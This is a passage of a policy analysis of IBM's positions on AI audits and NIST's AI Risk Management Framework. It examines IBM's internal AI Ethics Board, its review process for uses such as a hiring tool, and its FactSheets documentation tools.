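Version 1.0 of NIST's AI RMF advises organisations to involve internal experts who were not a system's front-line developers, independent assessors, or both. It adds that independent review can reduce internal bias and conflicts of interest. The retailer could therefore follow the framework by asking a colleague from another department, or an internal ethics board like IBM's, to check the hiring tool. NIST's Generative AI Profile went somewhat further and suggested policies for independent evaluation, with rigour proportionate to the risk. ITI had also asked for auditing requirements to match a system's risk.

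In practice, this is closer to IBM's position than to IAPS's, because a company can decline outside review and still follow the framework. But NIST accepted IAPS's main premise, that people who build a system are poorly placed to judge it.

In September 2023, IBM joined the voluntary commitments that the White House had negotiated with AI companies, which include testing by independent experts before a company releases a new model. This is consistent with its 2025 letter, since a company can welcome outside testers and still oppose a law that requires them. But it shows that IBM did not consider outside testing unworkable or too dangerous to its trade secrets. The disagreement is over who decides when an outsider tests a system and what the outsider may see, which the commitments leave to the company.

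The difference between voluntary and mandatory may be smaller than IBM's letter implies. Wallsten and Oh Lam argue in *Securing AI Agent Systems* (2026) that voluntary frameworks "rarely stay voluntary in effect". Courts may use a NIST standard to judge whether a company took reasonable care, and agencies and insurers may write it into their terms. If so, a recommendation for independent evaluation could, without any new law, become a condition of selling AI to the government. Companies that oppose mandatory audits and groups that want more scrutiny therefore both have reason to care about the exact wording of NIST's voluntary guidance.

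### IBM's position in 2026

The government has kept adding to its plans for testing AI, and proposals for independent assessors have followed. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* includes a proposal on Executive Order 14409, under which the government uses classified benchmarks and selects "trusted partners". According to the proposal, there are no established criteria for the "trusted partner" title, and nobody with the right expertise is in place to catch errors. The Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centres as third-party assessors of the evaluation standards, and NIST would publish criteria. Such outside checks would apply to the government's own tests as well as to companies.

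IBM's public statements in 2026 have focused more on security than on audits. In his 2 June *IBM Statement on A.I. Executive Order*, Krishna (2026) praised a new order on AI and cybersecurity and promised to support the federal effort to secure the country's digital infrastructure. He stressed the need to protect open-source software, which is consistent with IBM's case for openness the year before. He did not mention NIST or say who should check AI systems.

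Meanwhile, NIST (2026) had opened another round of comments in January, asking how to secure AI agents, which are systems that can act on their own, for instance by running code or making purchases. It accepted replies until 9 March. Wallsten and Oh Lam counted more than 80 substantive replies and found that the most common request was to extend NIST's existing frameworks to agents instead of building a new one. Trade groups including BSA and ITI asked for voluntary guidance that does not prescribe particular methods.

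Their roundup includes a filing from Red Hat, a software company IBM owns, but none from IBM itself. The roundup covers only a selection of filings, so IBM may still have filed. Red Hat was among the companies that recommended giving an agent only the permissions its task requires, isolating it from other systems and controlling what it does while it runs. These measures limit the damage a faulty agent can do, regardless of who tested it.

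## The IBM AI Ethics Board as an example for federal guidance

IBM would prefer that the law not require outside audits. Without that requirement, much depends on how well companies check their own AI. IBM's main example of how companies can do this is its AI Ethics Board, an internal group it formed in 2019 to set policy on technology ethics and review sensitive projects. IBM described the board to NIST in 2021, when the agency was starting work on the AI RMF, and in 2023 urged the Senate to expect something similar of other companies.

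### What IBM put forward

The board's co-chairs signed IBM's 2021 letter to NIST. They were Christina Montgomery, then IBM's chief privacy officer, and Francesca Rossi, its global leader for AI ethics. IBM described the board in two of its twelve answers. When NIST asked how organisations fit AI risks into their wider risk management, IBM replied that the board reviews and decides on the company's ethics policies, research, products and services. In its answer about inclusiveness and harm to individuals, groups and society, IBM called the board an "indispensable component" of how it reviews products that need extra scrutiny.

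Both questions were about what organisations already did, and IBM answered by describing its own practice. It did not ask NIST to recommend such boards to other companies. IBM was more direct about its technical tools, saying they could give NIST "a methodological foundation" for the framework. It named AI FactSheets, a format for documenting AI models, and two toolkits for developers. AI Fairness 360 helps them find bias in a model, and AI Explainability 360 helps them explain its outputs. IBM's April 2022 letter came from its government affairs office and does not mention the board.

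IBM made a stronger case to Congress for ethics boards. In *Testimony of Christina Montgomery* (2023), Montgomery told a Senate subcommittee that companies developing or using AI "must have (or be required to have)" strong internal governance, including a lead official for AI ethics and an ethics board "or similar function". The words in parentheses allow for a law requiring such bodies. Montgomery also wanted companies to be required to conduct impact assessments for higher-risk uses, whereas the letter she signed in February 2025 called for voluntary ones.

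In April 2022, the month of IBM's second letter, Montgomery also joined the National AI Advisory Committee, a group of 27 experts who advise the president and the National AI Initiative Office, according to CompTIA. This gave a co-chair of IBM's board a way to advise federal officials outside NIST's comment rounds. But Montgomery was only one member, and the appointment does not show that the committee endorsed boards like IBM's.

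### How the board reviews a proposed use

The Policy Advisory Committee, a group of IBM's most senior leaders, oversees the board. Below the board, each business unit has "focal points", employees who look for ethical problems in their unit's projects and are the first people a team consults. A looser advocacy network of employees promotes good practice across the company. IBM (2024) described this structure in a report on the board's first five years. Reed's *What should an AI ethics governance framework look like?* gives more detail on the review itself, drawing on a case study by the research firm Gartner.

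If an IBM business unit wanted to sell retailers a tool that ranks job applicants, the unit's focal point would ask what data the developers used, who will use the tool and where, and whether a customer could also use it for something harmful, such as choosing which employees to lay off. The focal point would also check the tool against privacy law, industry rules and IBM's ethical principles, and compare it with uses the board has already reviewed. IBM keeps a list of uses that require the board's approval.

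Focal points can handle low-risk projects themselves, probably including a tool that sorts a warehouse's email. A hiring tool would probably need a formal risk assessment and a review by the board, because it can keep people from getting jobs. The review ends with conditions that IBM calls guardrails, which for this tool might include a test for bias before each sale and a rule that a recruiter makes the final decision.

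IBM's five-year report does not explain what happens when people disagree. For instance, if a sales team argues that a guardrail will make it lose a contract, the report does not specify whether the team can appeal or whether the Policy Advisory Committee can overrule the board.

### How the process compares with the framework

NIST publishes a voluntary playbook for the AI RMF, with suggested actions and further reading for each outcome in the framework. NIST says it draws the suggestions from "best practices and research insights", so the playbook could in principle have included a company's working example. Most parts of IBM's process match an outcome in *Govern*, the part of the playbook on the "govern" function.

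| Part of IBM's process | Matching outcome under "govern" |
|---|---|
| Focal points in each business unit | 2.1: roles and lines of communication are clear |
| Focal points handle low-risk uses and send riskier ones to the board | 1.3: the level of risk management depends on the organisation's risk tolerance |
| Formal risk assessment | 4.2: teams document risks and potential impacts |
| Board members from different fields | 3.1: a diverse team informs decisions |
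| Policy Advisory Committee | 2.3: executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk |
| Yearly AI ethics education for all employees | 2.2: staff and partners receive training in AI risk |

IBM's board fits outcome 5.1 less closely. Under that outcome, organisations collect feedback from people outside the team that built a system, which IBM partly does by including board members from other departments. But NIST also suggests involving communities that the system may harm, and IBM's report describes no way for job applicants, or groups that represent them, to comment on a hiring tool. The board's fit with NIST's guidance on diverse teams may not last, because the AI Action Plan ordered a revision of the framework.

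These similarities do not show that NIST modelled anything on IBM. The outcomes are broad enough that many large companies with a working compliance department could match them. Banks are a more likely model for some of them, because the playbook repeatedly cites guidance from bank regulators on managing the risks of statistical models. IBM's 2021 letter also did not mention the focal points, the sorting of projects by risk or the Policy Advisory Committee, so NIST could not have learned about them from it.

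The playbook suggests that organisations set up "board committees" to oversee AI risk. In context, NIST appears to mean committees of a company's board of directors, which supervises the executives. IBM's ethics board, despite its name, consists of executives and other employees and answers to senior management.

### FactSheets and what NIST cited

The influence of IBM's documentation tools is easier to trace. A FactSheet records a model's purpose, measurable features of its data and performance, and how developers created and deployed it. For the hiring tool, it might list whose job applications the developers used for training, how often the tool wrongly rejects men and women, and which kinds of job they never tested it for. Montgomery compared FactSheets to nutrition labels.

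A FactSheet has no fixed list of contents. *A Methodology for Creating AI FactSheets* (Richards, Piorkowski and colleagues, 2020), which IBM attached to its 2021 letter, describes a method for deciding what to include and reports that the researchers used it to document nearly two dozen models. They all worked at IBM Research, so their experience shows that the method was usable inside IBM but is little evidence of how easily other companies could apply it.

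NIST lists two papers on FactSheets as further reading under outcome 1.4, which covers transparent policies and documentation. One is a 2019 article by Arnold, Bellamy, Hind and colleagues in IBM's research journal. The other, *A Human-Centered Methodology for Creating AI FactSheets* (Richards, Piorkowski and colleagues, 2021), is a later paper from the team whose work IBM had sent. NIST therefore knew of IBM's research and thought it worth reading, but it did not simply copy the reference from IBM's letter.

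NIST did not adopt FactSheets as its method. The same reading list includes rival formats such as Model Cards and Datasheets for Datasets, and NIST gives Datasheets for Datasets more prominence by also listing it under several other outcomes. NIST suggests documenting details such as a system's scope, limitations, training data and test results, which would fit any of these formats.

The playbook also lists material from other companies, including Microsoft's template and guide for impact assessments, a Salesforce model for judging how mature a company's AI ethics work is, and the BSA framework that IBM had recommended. Elsewhere, NIST names Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard as a resource on transparency. IBM's board does not appear in the entries on roles, executive responsibility or risk culture, where it would fit best, possibly because other companies can fill in Microsoft's template,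 while IBM's letter only briefly described a committee. IBM offered the board as an example, but no documentation shows that federal guidance adopted it.

NIST has since moved closer to standardising the kind of information a FactSheet holds. In July 2026, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) set out draft templates for describing datasets and models to the public. The document, one of the "zero drafts" that NIST is writing for standards bodies, does not cover whole AI systems because NIST considers the practice of documenting them less mature. IBM's FactSheets can cover a complete service as well as a model. Under NIST's templates, a retailer could read standardised information about the model in its hiring tool but not about the software built around it.

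### What an internal board can and cannot do

An internal board has some advantages over an outside auditor because its members know the company's products and can see plans, code and customer contracts that the company might never show an outsider. But according to Gartner's case study, legal teams and review boards often cannot see how the business uses AI. IBM's focal points are a sensible response because they work alongside the people proposing each project.

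An internal board can also act early, while a hiring tool, for example, is still a proposal and easy to change. An audit after the sale may find that the tool has already rejected people unfairly. A board can have real authority, whereas an outside critic can embarrass a company but usually cannot stop a product. IBM first planned for its board to "discuss, advise and guide (eventually govern)" the company's AI, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, and by 2021 IBM was telling NIST that the board issued decisions.

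The best evidence that IBM's board has used such authority is the company's withdrawal from facial recognition. Montgomery told the Senate that the board was "central" to IBM's decision to stop offering general-purpose facial recognition and analysis products. But this is a co-chair's account, and Montgomery did not say whether the board proposed the withdrawal or endorsed a choice that senior leaders had already made. Montgomery also cited the public debate over the technology, so outside pressure may have mattered as much as internal review. IBM could still supply facial recognition for particular uses, since the decision covered only "general-purpose" products.

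The main weakness of such a board is its lack of independence. IBM's senior leaders oversee the board, and in 2024 its members included the general manager responsible for IBM's data and AI software products. Someone in that job knows the products well but has an incentive to sell them. NIST's playbook suggests policies to prevent conflicts of interest and to counteract "market incentives" that interfere with managing risk. NIST also suggests keeping reviewers separate from developers, but this helps only partly when both depend on the same company's sales.

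Focal points face a similar conflict, because they represent the business unit whose projects they assess. If a focal point underrates the hiring tool's risk, the board may never see the tool. Gartner counted faster approval of low-risk projects as a benefit of IBM's system, and it probably is one when the focal point has judged the risk correctly. The other benefits Reed reports from the case study are more reviews, closer alignment across the company and a better-prepared board. Like faster approval, these concern how smoothly the process runs, and none is evidence that IBM's products do less harm.

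Outsiders could judge the board by its results despite its lack of independence, but IBM publishes little about them. Its five-year report states that IBM had trained more than 600 suppliers in technology ethics by the end of 2023, and that its catalogue of AI risks, the AI Risk Atlas, has over 60 entries. It does not state how many proposed uses the board has reviewed, refused or changed. IBM's *Data and Policies*, which covers 2025, reports 55 recordable work injuries and 20.67 million hours of employee learning, but gives no figures on AI reviews.

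Examples of reviews would be more useful than a count of refusals, since a low count could mean either that focal points fix most problems early or that the board approves almost everything. IBM could describe what a team proposed, what the board changed and why, without naming the customer. It is already fairly open about its models. In *Testimony of David Cox* (2025), Cox, who leads IBM's research on AI models, told a Senate subcommittee that IBM discloses what data goes into its main Granite models and that its models had ranked above those of its peers in a transparency index by Stanford researchers. If IBM can publish details of its training data, it could probably publish a few anonymised reviews.

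IBM also has a commercial interest in promoting its board. It sells AI governance software and consulting, and its watsonx.governance product includes the AI Risk Atlas, which grew out of the board's work. In a statement published by IBM, Rossi called the board's materials and lessons "indispensable and practical guidance" for IBM, its clients and other companies. Some companies that follow IBM's example may buy the tools from IBM.

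### The board in 2026

IBM now calls the board the IBM Responsible Technology Board, and its remit explicitly includes emerging technologies such as quantum computing. Rossi is still a co-chair, now alongside Betsy Greytok. On its responsible technology page, IBM quotes the two comparing governance to a car's brakes, which "give us the ability to drive faster".

Montgomery left IBM for General Motors in 2025. Bloomberg Law's *GM Hires IBM's Top AI Governance Lawyer as Ex-Law Head Exits* (2025) reported that an IBM spokesman declined to say whether the company planned to replace Montgomery. Cox testified that July, two years after Montgomery had urged other companies to set up ethics boards. Cox described the Integrated Governance Program, a company-wide compliance system for data, privacy, security and AI, but did not mention IBM's ethics board. The hearing was about AI in finance, so the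 omission may reflect the subject more than any loss of standing for the board.
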